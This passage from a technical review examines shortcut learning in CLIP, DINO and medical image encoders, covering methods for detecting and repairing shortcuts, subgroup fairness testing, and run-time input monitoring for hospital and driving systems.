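| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
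|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

Adding the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and the other encoders' by less than one. The type of error is even stronger evidence of a shortcut. Of CLIP's 78 errors on the 400 images with logos, 43 were trucks that it classified as garbage trucks. For the other encoders, this mistake made up less than 15% of errors.

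The fish results are less clear. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points on photographs with people, compared with 2.0 for the supervised network. SimCLR lost 3.6 points, but it did no better on photographs without people, so its loss may come from the changed mix of classes. The errors of both self-supervised networks still suggest a shortcut. On photographs with people, more than 70% of their mistakes were guesses of one of the six fish classes in which people appear most often, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

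Each behavior makes sense given the training objective. CLIP is trained to pick the right caption from thousands, and printed words or a face often narrow the choice. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match two crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle appears in most crops, so representing the person is enough to match them, and also representing the fish hardly improves the loss. A logo in the corner falls outside many crops, which probably explains why these two networks ignore it.

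The supervised network looks the most reliable here, but it had an advantage because its training labels included these truck and fish classes. Supervised networks also learn shortcuts. In 2023, Neuhaus and colleagues reported that ImageNet classifiers can treat graffiti as a sign of a freight car.

Kauffmann's team concludes that such shortcuts come less from the data than from the learning method. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) supports this conclusion, finding that three models with the same architecture but different training relied to different degrees on regions outside the object. But CLIP's training images also differed from those of the other three ResNets, so the truck test can't separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of the data.

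### Text supervision and sensitivity to text

Liu and colleagues compared CLIP and DINO encoders that had the same architecture and were trained on the same 10 million images. The encoders were about equally good at ImageNet classification with a linear probe (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO). When the team connected each encoder to the same language model, the CLIP version correctly answered 47.5% of questions about text in images, and the DINO version 40.0%. On general questions and on charts and documents, the two were within 0.2 points of each other. With a newer language model, the gap on text questions shrank to 3.8 points.

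A second test used images that each showed a different letter or number. Their average similarity was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the characters better. For images of simple patterns such as grids and dots, DINO's average was slightly lower than CLIP's (0.478 against 0.497), so the difference on characters isn't explained by DINO giving higher similarities to all images.

This is good evidence that training on captions makes an encoder more sensitive to text, at least at this scale. Some of the gap could come from DINO's use of small crops, which may cut words into pieces. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's barely changed the average score across all the question sets (41.4% and 40.8%), so SigLIP encoders are probably about as sensitive to text.

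Multimodal models are much more useful when they can read text, such as signs. But this ability becomes a weakness when the text is irrelevant to the question. In a typographic attack, for example, a wrong name written on an object misleads CLIP.

### Shortcuts that people can't see

A heat map can reveal a logo, but it's poor at finding a faint cue spread across the whole image. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues found that encoders store traces of the camera and of processing such as JPEG compression, and that these traces can change which images count as similar. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. In a large public set of captioned images, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so traces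 of the lens are a clue to the subject.

One of their tests classifies an image by its nearest neighbours under two conditions. In the first, the reference images of the correct class have the same JPEG settings as the test image, and all others have different settings. In the second, it is the other way round. The sensitivity is the difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta=\lvert A_{\text{correct class shares settings}}-A_{\text{other classes share settings}}\rvert$$

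If compression doesn't affect the encoder's judgement of similarity, $\Delta$ is zero.

To test the cause, the team gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG setting and varied how many of its images followed it. The stronger the link between class and JPEG setting, the more a ResNet-50 trained on the images depended on compression, and strong links made it worse at classifying ordinary photographs. It also became better at detecting resizing and the make of the camera, although the team had varied only compression. Similarly, among CLIP-style models trained on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, those whose training images had a stronger link between subject and camera settings were more easily misled by the camera.

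Stojnić and colleagues also tested released encoders and found DINO and DINOv2 less sensitive than the vision-language ones. They attribute this to the lack of labels or captions in DINO's training. The image distortions used in training may matter just as much. Adding DINOv2's distortions (colour changes, blur and conversion to grey) to a supervised ResNet-50's training greatly reduced its sensitivity to processing and camera traces.

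Kauffmann's team found a related fault in PatchCore, which detects manufacturing defects by using a pretrained network's vectors to compare image patches with stored examples. When the team switched to a resizing method that produces cleaner images, PatchCore's average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and its score on toothbrushes from 0.89 to 0.64. Blurring every image, in both training and use, raised the average to 0.96. An auditor can run this kind of test without any explanation method by processing the same photographs in two ways and comparing the results.

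### DINOv3 and medical encoders

Nobody appears to have repeated the truck and fish tests on DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP, but other recent studies have run related tests on some of these encoders. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained a linear head on DINOv3 to tell freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. To find what the head relied on, they changed one sparse autoencoder feature of an image at a time, had an image generator draw the result, and checked whether the head's prediction changed.

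A feature named "tracks" changed the answer in 40 verified cases. The generated pictures showed that the name was misleading, because the feature represented a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. The link between this view and one type of car probably came from the head's training photographs, since DINOv3 learned without class labels. A head can therefore learn shortcuts from its own training data even when the encoder is good.

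A well-known shortcut involves chest drains, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier that detects collapsed lungs by looking for drains finds mostly patients who have already been diagnosed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had earlier found that a supervised network scored an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the frozen encoder of MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, and found a much smaller gap, with scores of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

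They also measured the probes' confidence at different depths and interpreted a rise in the late layers as a sign of a drain shortcut. This is weak evidence because confidence rose among patients with a collapsed lung whether or not they had a drain, so the late layers may be where the network recognises the disease. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of the five images the team examined, three were labelled "no drain" but showed one. A more direct test would check whether the classifier scores collapsed lungs without drains above healthy lungs with drains. A classifier that relied on drains would do badly on this test, even if its AUROC within each group was high.

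Pathology provides stronger evidence about self-supervised training, which most pathology encoders use. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compares how often a tissue image's 50 nearest neighbours share its cancer type with how often they come from the same hospital. Of the ten encoders, only Virchow2 had neighbours that shared the cancer type more often. As *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) recounts, a classifier could identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy from the outputs of nine of the ten encoders. Misclassified images also tended to receive the cancer type of similar images from the same hospital, so information about the hospital affected the predictions.

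More training data seems to help, but not enough. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 pathology encoders and found a correlation of 0.692 between training set size and robustness, but none was fully robust. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) draws that conclusion from an audit of 194 models.

### Removing the cue from the encoder

Once an inspector has found a shortcut, the most direct repair is to remove the parts of the encoder that respond to it. In CLIP's ResNet-50, Kauffmann's team removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. (A feature map holds one unit's values across the image.)

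| Feature maps removed | Ordinary trucks (%) | Trucks with logo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing five or ten maps eliminated the logo's effect without making ordinary trucks harder to recognise. Removing 20 also eliminated it, but the encoder lost information needed to recognise trucks. The study tested this repair only on trucks, and the same change might harm a head that reads road signs. Developers should therefore choose how many maps to remove by testing on validation images from several tasks.

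Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, developed a similar repair for the ViT versions of CLIP. They placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of the class token's attention to the patches went to the text. For an attention head that gives patch $t$ the weight $a_t(x)$ in image $x$, the score is

$$T=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}a_t(x)}{\sum_t a_t(x)}$$

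A few attention heads, all in the second half of the network, had very high scores. The team switched off heads in order of their score, skipping any whose removal didn't improve accuracy on images with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point, having switched off at most 10.1% of the heads. Accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet with misleading words rose by up to 22.06 points, while accuracy on the ordinary images fell by less than one. The largest loss on any other image set was 1.74 points, on a set of aircraft types, perhaps because lettering helps to identify aircraft.

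The repair changes only what these attention heads add to the class token, so it would do little to protect a multimodal language model that takes CLIP's patch tokens. But the model would probably keep most of its ability to read text in images.

Hufe's method requires images in which the position of the text is known. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) shows how to find the relevant attention heads without labels. Across five versions of CLIP, suppressing these heads improved classification under typographic attack by up to 46.9% and worsened it on general images by at most 1%. A variant that adjusts which heads it suppresses at test time reduces this loss further. Older defences, reviewed in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), include fine-tuning CLIP on examples of the attack and adding a learned transformation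 to its output.

Fine-tuning the whole encoder can change far more than the shortcut. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and found that only 19% of the original sparse autoencoder features remained. Their remedy, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_1\lVert\Delta r-W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^0=0}\lvert s_k\rvert$$

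Here $\Delta r$ is the change in an image's embedding, $\Delta s$ is the change in the strengths of its $p$ features, and $W_d$ is the matrix of feature directions. The first penalty discourages changes that the existing features can't express. The second discourages using features that were inactive for that image before fine-tuning ($s_k^0=0$).

SAE-FT kept 78% of the features. Its accuracy averaged 64.6% on four altered versions of ImageNet, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of this gain doesn't require a sparse autoencoder, since penalising $\lVert\Delta r\rVert^2$ gave 64.5%. The difference between SAE-FT and this penalty was larger on wildlife photographs from new locations (an F1 score of 38.1 against 34.7), though SAE-FT's score varied by about 1.6 between runs.

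SAE-FT has a basic limitation as a repair for shortcuts because it preserves the encoder's existing features, including bad ones. If CLIP already has a strong feature for logos, fine-tuning can make it stronger without a penalty. A developer who has identified that feature could add a penalty on it, but the main experiments don't test this.

### Repairing the head, or adding a layer

It is often easier to leave the encoder alone. Suppose the shortcut lies along a direction $d$ of length 1. One can subtract it from an embedding $v$, as when suppressing a feature. For a linear head with weights $w$, the new score is

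$$w\cdot\big(v-(v\cdot d)\,d\big)=\big(w-(w\cdot d)\,d\big)\cdot v$$

so removing the direction from the encoder's output has the same effect on this head as removing it from the head's weights. Changing the weights leaves every other head as it was. Either way, the head also loses any valid information that lies along $d$.

Bender and colleagues repaired their DINOv3 head by training it further on generated pictures. A person, or a program acting as the teacher, decides once for each feature whether it is a valid reason for the answer. Correcting the "tracks" feature raised the average accuracy across combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the errors. The encoder didn't change, so the repair didn't affect other heads that use it.

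Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer between the encoder and its heads. They trained it to keep each vector close to the original while making it hard for a classifier to identify the JPEG settings. This also reduced sensitivity to other kinds of processing and to the camera, which is encouraging because an earlier study had found that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen others. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images stayed the same or rose slightly. On altered versions of ImageNet, the layer helped the vision-language models and a supervised ConvNeXt most, but it sometimes made DINOv2 worse. The layer may do more harm than good when an encoder is already fairly insensitive, as DINOv2 is.

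Kauffmann's team argues for repairing the encoder, because otherwise every new head needs its own repair. This is persuasive when no head has a legitimate use for the cue, as with a hospital's stain in a cancer classifier. But a cue that misleads one head can be useful to another. Text misleads a truck classifier but is essential for reading documents. Traces of processing can mislead an object classifier, but Stojnić and colleagues found that networks more sensitive to them were better at detecting AI-generated images. In such cases an added layer is a better choice, since each head can use either the original or the cleaned vectors.

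These repairs help little if the encoder doesn't represent the right evidence. In CLIP, the trucks were still recognisable after the team removed the text. Barlow Twins seems to represent fish weakly when a person is in the picture, so removing the person from its vectors could leave a head with little evidence of the fish. The study reports no repair for that case, and the realistic options are to train the encoder further on fish or use a different one.

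Changing a shared encoder also changes the inputs of heads that had no problem, so every head needs testing again. The tests should include new versions of the cue, such as handwriting if the repair used printed logos, because a repair may work only on the examples that guided it. Kömen and colleagues combined two repairs, standardising the colours of tissue images and correcting the encoders' vectors for differences between hospitals, but accuracy still dropped on images from a different hospital. Researchers have since begun to retrain the encoders themselves, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applies this to ten encoders.

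## Deciding whether an encoder can be used where safety matters

A team that has repaired a shortcut still has to decide whether to use the system. Interpretability methods can help support or refute a narrow claim about one encoder with one head in one place. They can't show that an encoder is safe in general, because different heads use different information from it and images differ from one hospital or street to another.

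The main example is a classifier that flags possible collapsed lungs in chest X-rays so that radiologists look at those images first. It is a linear head on a frozen encoder, and a hospital is choosing between three encoders. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) includes all three in its comparison. The supervised one is a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network trained on the disease labels of several X-ray collections. RAD-DINO is DINOv2 trained further on chest X-rays without labels. BiomedCLIP is a CLIP-type encoder for biomedical images and text.

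The inspection has seven steps, and a failure at any of them should stop deployment until someone has fixed the cause.

| Step | Stop if | What the step can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | No test result could refute it | Whether the agreed error rates are acceptable, which is a clinical judgement |
| 2. Fix the encoder, preprocessing, head and threshold | The supplier can change one of them without notice, or all the test images may have been in the pretraining data | Whether the fixed version is any good |
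| 3. Choose the layers | The head's input lacks information that the task needs | Whether the head uses what is there |
| 4. Search for shortcuts without labels | The search finds a cue that no specialist would accept, and nobody has tested its effect | That there are no other shortcuts |
| 5. Intervene on suspected causes | Removing the cue pushes the error rates past the agreed limits | The effect of causes that nobody suspected |
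| 6. Check held-out subgroups | Any group's confidence interval extends past an agreed limit | Why groups differ, or how unrecorded groups fare |
| 7. Repeat after any fine-tuning | The new version fails an earlier test, even if its overall accuracy rose | What the next change will do |

### Stating the claim and fixing the system

A claim about a model's accuracy should be specific enough for a test to disprove it. Instead of "The model detects collapsed lungs accurately", the claim could be that, on frontal X-rays of adults from this hospital's scanners, the classifier detects at least 80% of collapsed lungs and raises at most 20 false alarms per 100 X-rays without a collapsed lung. The claim should hold for men and women, for each age band and for patients without chest drains, since the classifier might otherwise be relying on the drains used to treat collapsed lungs.

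The hospital should also work out how many patients it needs to test. If the classifier catches 45 of 50 collapsed lungs (90%) in patients without drains, the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the result would not establish that the classifier meets the 80% minimum.

Public test sets may be of little use for comparing the three encoders. Lotfinia's team checked its 125,992 test X-rays against the released list of RAD-DINO's pretraining images and found 114,625 of them on it. The DenseNet was trained on the same collections and also on their labels. Only images that none of the three encoders could have been trained on, such as the hospital's own recent X-rays, give a fair comparison.

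The type of head matters for privacy as well as accuracy. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested whether an attacker could tell from a head's outputs which patients' X-rays were in its training data. On RAD-DINO, a linear head and a network with one hidden layer diagnosed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.772 and 0.766, but the attack's AUC was 0.694 against the linear head and 0.907 against the network. The test simulates a well-informed attacker who can train many similar heads, so the risk in practice may be lower. The linear head is still the better choice here, because it leaked less and was no less accurate.

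### Choosing layers and looking for cues

For all three versions, the inspection starts at the head's input. In Lotfinia's set-up, that is the pooled features before the DenseNet's old classification layer, RAD-DINO's last-layer class token, or BiomedCLIP's vector in the space it shares with text. The input is less obvious in some other systems. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) presents a decoder that outlines polyps from the attention keys of DINO's last layer, so inspecting that encoder's output tokens would mean studying vectors the decoder never receives.

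A probe at the head's input can test whether drains are easy to detect there. The result may depend on the encoder. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that RAD-DINO's training favours long, continuous structures such as tubes and lines, while CLIP-type encoders may miss them because radiology reports often leave devices out. If this hypothesis is right, RAD-DINO makes the drain shortcut easier for a head to learn, but also easier to audit, because a probe can use the same information to sort X-rays by whether they show a drain.

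Middle layers can help locate a cue if there are enough cases. Pedersen and colleagues placed 17 probes along MedCLIP's encoder and trained them to detect collapsed lungs in PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection. The probes' confidence jumped at the third block. Pedersen's team suggests scanner noise as a possible cause, because earlier researchers had seen a similar early rise in networks trained on images with artificial noise. But the test set had only four collapsed lungs from one of the two scanner makes, and that scanner's images also carry a printed "R". The jump could therefore be due to scanner noise, the printed letter or chance.

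The search for shortcuts differs most between the three versions. The DenseNet still has its original disease outputs, so an inspector can compare heat maps for those outputs with heat maps for the new head's score. RAD-DINO has no named outputs, so the best start is to map what makes pairs of flagged X-rays similar. With BiomedCLIP, the inspector can also query the images with phrases such as "chest tube" or "portable X-ray". Written marks deserve particular attention with BiomedCLIP, because annotations misled the PubMedCLIP classifier for COVID-19.

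Sparse autoencoders can suggest cues that nobody thought to look for. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoder features were easier to interpret than MedCLIP's raw coordinates. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, a study of eye photographs, Sharma (2026) showed an ophthalmologist 19 features of RETFound, a self-supervised retinal encoder. The ophthalmologist judged 13 clinically meaningful and rejected six, four of which responded to image borders or poor image quality. One rejected feature predicted cataract and responded to haze. Cataracts cloud the lens, so haze may be a more valid cue than the ophthalmologist's verdict suggests, and a second reader would be useful.

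The dictionary has to be learned from images that contain the relevant diseases and devices. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 CT and MRI images, but the collection excludes pathological cases. Its features for organs and scan types would be little help in finding drains. Good reconstruction isn't enough. In the same study, autoencoders trained on an encoder with random weights explained up to 91.5% of the variance, but classifiers using their features reached AUCs of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with about 0.91 for classifiers using the two trained encoders' full vectors.

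### Testing whether a cue changes the diagnosis

To test whether the classifier relies on the drain, the hospital can edit the drain out of X-rays that also show a collapsed lung, then count how many the classifier still flags. As a control, it can edit an area of the same size elsewhere in each image. If the classifier still flags fewer than 80% of the X-rays with the drain removed, it fails the test. The hospital can also check, without editing any images, whether the classifier scores collapsed lungs without drains higher than healthy lungs with drains.

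Nobody can edit a patient's age out of an X-ray so simply. Researchers instead remove the directions for age and sex from the encoder's vectors, retrain the disease classifier and measure the change in AUC:

$$\Delta=\text{AUC}_{\text{erased}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{original}}$$

A negative $\Delta$ has two possible explanations. The classifier may use age because older people in the dataset are ill more often, or the disease may change the image in the same way as ageing does. Sharma separates these by pairing each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of the same age. Age and sex then no longer predict the diagnosis, so a loss that remains points to an overlap between disease and ageing. Removing any two directions costs a little accuracy, so the test subtracts the average loss when the patients' ages and sexes are shuffled:

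$$E=\Delta_{\text{matched}}-\operatorname{mean}_k\,\Delta^{(k)}_{\text{shuffled}}$$

Sharma applied this to RAD-DINO and two DINOv2 models, with heads for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs. Before matching, erasure lowered the AUC by 0.013 to 0.026. After matching on age and sex, $E$ was within 0.001 of zero in every case. Sharma concludes that the heads used age and sex as shortcuts.

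That conclusion is better supported for X-rays than for eye photographs. To check the test's sensitivity, Sharma deliberately created an overlap by shifting the vectors of ill patients half a standard deviation along the age direction. For one of the DINOv2 models on X-rays, this gave an $E$ of −0.024, far from the real value of −0.0002. For RETFound on eye photographs, it gave only −0.007, barely beyond the 0.005 that the test can resolve, because the retrained classifier recovered most of the lost signal from other directions. The test could therefore easily miss a real but modest overlap in eye photographs.

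"Shortcut" also has a broad meaning here. Older people have more heart disease, and a doctor may reasonably take age into account. The claim should state whether the classifier may do so too. If the hospital's software already combines the image score with the patient's age, it will count age twice when the score also reflects age.

Erasure isn't a complete repair either. On one set of eye photographs, a small neural network could tell which RETFound vectors came from people over 60 with an AUC of 0.722 before erasure and 0.721 after the more thorough of two erasure methods. The method protects only against linear classifiers, so a hospital that later replaces the linear head with a neural network could bring the shortcut back. Askari and Golnari found that erasing sex, race and age narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often the classifier called ill patients healthy but did not improve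 privacy, so fairness and privacy need separate tests.

In pathology, the scanner is often the equivalent of the drain. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used images of the same prostate tissue from two scanners to find the sparse autoencoder features that best told the scanners apart. They set those features to zero and trained a head to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

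| Input to the head | Two known scanners | Four unseen preparation or scanning conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 68.4 | 61.4 |
| All 3,840 features | 69.3 | 60.9 |
| 256 scanner features removed | 69.6 | 61.0 |
| 3,500 scanner features removed | 69.2 | 62.2 |

Even the best repair recovered less than one of the seven points that the original vectors lost in unseen conditions. On unusually thin tissue sections, it did worse than the original vectors (58.6 against 60.5). A laboratory that plans to change its scanner or slide preparation should treat this result as a reason not to proceed, although the features help show what the head responds to.

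### Checking groups of patients

Lotfinia and colleagues fitted 117 chest X-ray classifiers on nine encoders, including the three in this example. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no classifier showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups, but many showed one in false-positive rate. In one hospital, 107 classifiers had a significant difference, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. In the other, 54 did, with a median gap of 6.

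Both results can hold at once because the AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients within a group. If all the scores in one group are slightly higher, the ranking stays the same, but more of that group's patients, both healthy and ill, score above the shared threshold. The group with the most false alarms may therefore also have the fewest missed diagnoses.

Some difference between groups arises by chance. The team measured this by resampling patients many times. Let $\hat m_j$ be the rate for group $j$ and $m^*_{jb}$ the same rate in resample $b$. The observed difference and the difference expected by chance are

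$$\hat\Delta=\max_j \hat m_j-\min_j \hat m_j,\qquad \Delta^{\circ}_b=\max_j(m^*_{jb}-\hat m_j)-\min_j(m^*_{jb}-\hat m_j)$$

A difference is significant if $\hat\Delta$ exceeds nearly all the values of $\Delta^{\circ}_b$. The resampling should draw patients, with all their images, because several X-rays of one person are not independent. For false-positive rates, the difference expected by chance was about twice as large as it would be if the images were independent.

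Combining test data from different hospitals can also make differences between hospitals look like differences between patient groups. In the combined data, the RAD-DINO classifier for collapsed lungs raised false alarms on 34 of 100 X-rays of Asian patients and 11 of 100 X-rays of Hispanic or Latino patients. This gap may largely reflect the hospitals, because every Hispanic or Latino patient in the test set came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients came from the other.

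The study found no significant differences in AUROC, but a typical test in the first hospital could detect only differences above about 0.08, so it could have missed smaller ones. The study does show convincingly that changing the encoder is unlikely to remove the gap in false alarms. The pattern was the same for supervised, self-supervised and image-text encoders that the team trained itself, and even for an encoder with random weights. A hospital that finds such a gap should examine the threshold before retraining anything. However, the study didn't test new thresholds, and setting them by race raises legal and ethical questions.

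If radiologists will see the score as a probability, its calibration needs a separate check. Among patients the classifier scores at 90%, about nine in ten should have a collapsed lung. Pedersen's probes on MedCLIP ranked patients well but were overconfident. Radiologists could still use such a score to order a list of patients, but the software shouldn't display it as a probability.

### After fine-tuning

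Fine-tuning can strengthen a shortcut without changing overall accuracy. Sharma retrained the last 4 of RETFound's 24 layers to detect glaucoma, on a set of 420 eyes in which the healthy people were younger than the patients. The AUC was 0.826 before and 0.827 to 0.837 after, depending on the run. But among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On a larger set of 6,713 images, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.91, and the gain held when Sharma compared people of the same age. The two sets differ in size and in how strongly age correlates with glaucoma, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. A hospital that fine-tunes on a few hundred local X-rays has a set closer in size to the first.

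Some inspection tools stop working after fine-tuning. BiomedCLIP's image vectors may no longer line up with its text encoder, which would make text queries unreliable. The DenseNet's old disease outputs no longer fit its changed features. For RAD-DINO, any linear map into CLIP's space and any sparse autoencoder need refitting. Steps that depend only on the head's output, such as editing the drain out of the image, work unchanged, so they are the best ones to automate.

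### When the weights are closed

Some suppliers offer an encoder only as an online service. If the service returns embeddings, the hospital can still fit probes, compare neighbours and erase directions, but it can't examine earlier layers or attention. If it returns only a score, the hospital can still edit images to see how the score changes, and compare scores between groups.

Sharma proposes two further checks that need only scores and patient records: the correlation between score and age among people without the disease, and the drop in AUC when ill and healthy patients are matched by age. On chest X-rays, the first check gave correlations of 0.16 to 0.27, so the scores contained some information about age. Neither check shows where that information comes from. The healthy group may also include older people with early disease that isn't in their records, which would produce a correlation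 even without a shortcut.

A closed encoder can also change without warning. The hospital can send the same few hundred reference images every day and compare the outputs with the original outputs it stored. If the outputs change and the supplier can't explain why, the hospital should switch the system off until it has repeated the tests.

### A driving system with several heads

Suppose a delivery vehicle runs one frozen DINOv3 encoder. Its patch tokens feed a head that outlines the road and the people on it, a second head that estimates distance, and a language model that answers a remote operator's questions. Each of these three components needs its own performance claim. For example, evidence that the first head outlines at least 99% of pedestrians within 30 metres in daylight is not evidence that the language model can read a road sign.

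The choice of layer matters more here than in the hospital because the heads depend on local detail. The last layers of large encoders that learn from hidden patches can lose texture, so a head that has to recognise ice or wet leaves should be compared with one connected to an earlier layer. A CLIP-type encoder would probably work better with the language model for signs, but its patch tokens often encode something elsewhere in the image, which is dangerous for a head that has to locate pedestrians. Using two encoders may be worth the extra computation.

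The heads also can't serve as independent checks on each other. Two independent systems that each miss 1% of pedestrians would both miss the same one about once in 10,000 cases, but the two heads may do so once in 100 if they fail because the encoder didn't represent the pedestrian. The team should count joint failures on test drives, and not treat the heads as backups for each other if they fail together much more often than independent systems would. A radar or a separate camera system is a better backup. The language model's account of the scene is not evidence of why the first head braked, because it is a third, separate reading of the same tokens.

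To test a suspected cause, the team can replace the tokens covering a pedestrian with tokens from the empty road and record the effect on all three outputs. The team should then test with real or edited images, because a swapped token may be unlike any input the heads received in training. If the team then fine-tunes the encoder to improve one head, it has to test all three again.

### Using features as run-time monitors

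Tests before release can't cover every image, so some systems also check each input while they run. A common method fits a probability distribution $p$ to the embeddings of ordinary images and raises an alarm when a new embedding $z$ is too unlikely:

$$-\log p(z)>\tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets the balance between false alarms and missed cases. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares several encoders and ways of fitting $p$. Gaussian mixtures and normalising flows, two flexible kinds of distribution, gave the best balance of speed and detection. One method that compares every new image with all the stored ones was too slow for real-time use.

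The error rates are high. With the true-positive rate set at 95%, the false-positive rates in one comparison were:

| Encoder | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 63.7 |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 63.3 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50x4 | 56.5 |
| DINOv2-B | 57.1 |
| DINOv2-L | 47.6 |

Studies differ in whether they count unusual or ordinary images as positive. If unusual images are positive, the best monitor here catches 95% of them but also raises false alarms on nearly half of ordinary images. At ten frames a second, that is almost five false alarms every second, whereas one per hour would require a false alarm rate of about 0.003%. If ordinary images are positive, the monitor misses nearly half of the unusual ones and still raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary ones. Neither result is good enough for the monitor to be the only safeguard, and it is more useful for choosing which recordings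 engineers should review.

A feature monitor can also miss errors caused by shortcuts, however well its threshold is set, because it detects unusual inputs and these errors often occur on ordinary ones. For example, an X-ray of a healthy patient with a chest drain looks like many others in the training data, so the monitor doesn't flag it when the classifier wrongly reports disease. If the monitor uses the same encoder as the head, neither can detect anything that the encoder fails to represent.

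*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring the sensors, the context, and the model's delays and outputs as well as the images, and checking whether the original safety argument still holds. In the hospital, that could mean tracking the share of X-rays that the classifier flags each week on each scanner. A sudden rise on one scanner is a reason to stop and investigate, even if each image looks normal on its own.

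### A readable encoder or a more capable one

The argument for the supervised encoder is that people may understand it better, as Colin and colleagues found with a supervised ViT-B. This matters because an inspector who misunderstands a feature may miss a shortcut or remove a valid cue. But their study used everyday photographs, and the supervised DenseNet in the hospital's comparison is a different kind of network. Nobody has shown that radiologists find the DenseNet's features easier to understand than RAD-DINO's.

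Training an encoder on medical images doesn't guarantee readable features. Wesp's team compared DINOv3 with BiomedParse, an encoder built for biomedical images. A language model picked the right description out of five for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features. The test used a language model and images of normal anatomy, so it is weak evidence of how well doctors would understand features for disease.

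Self-supervised encoders may transfer better than supervised ones to a new hospital. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) trained heads on two ResNet-18 encoders using X-rays from one collection, then tested them on another. The AUC was 0.82 with the supervised encoder and 0.87 with the self-supervised one. When they also retrained part of the encoder, the scores were closer, at 0.85 and 0.88. However, the supervised encoder was originally trained on everyday photographs and the self-supervised one on chest X-rays, which could explain the whole difference. The study also doesn't report how much the results varied between runs.

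Differences within one kind of encoder can be much larger. *HERO* reports how often a tissue image's nearest neighbours show the same kind of tissue but come from a different hospital. On a set of breast cancer images, the share ranged from 0.019 for Phikon-v2 to 0.836 for HERO, although both are self-supervised pathology encoders. HERO's developers ran the tests themselves, but Virchow2, from another developer, reached 0.806. HERO was the most robust encoder by this measure, but it scored slightly below two of its rivals on a separate set of classification and segmentation tasks.

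For most safety-critical uses, it makes sense to choose the encoder that does best on the intervention and subgroup tests, and to use readability to choose between close candidates. Those tests measure the errors that could harm someone, whereas it is still an assumption that encoders with readable features make fewer harmful errors. Readability matters more if people have to read features in their daily work, for example if a pathologist sees the five strongest features for each slide. The case for using the encoder then depends partly on whether the pathologists understand those features, and the hospital has to test this with its own pathologists.

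### What the rules require

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, which include AI for a list of sensitive uses and AI in products that need third-party approval, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

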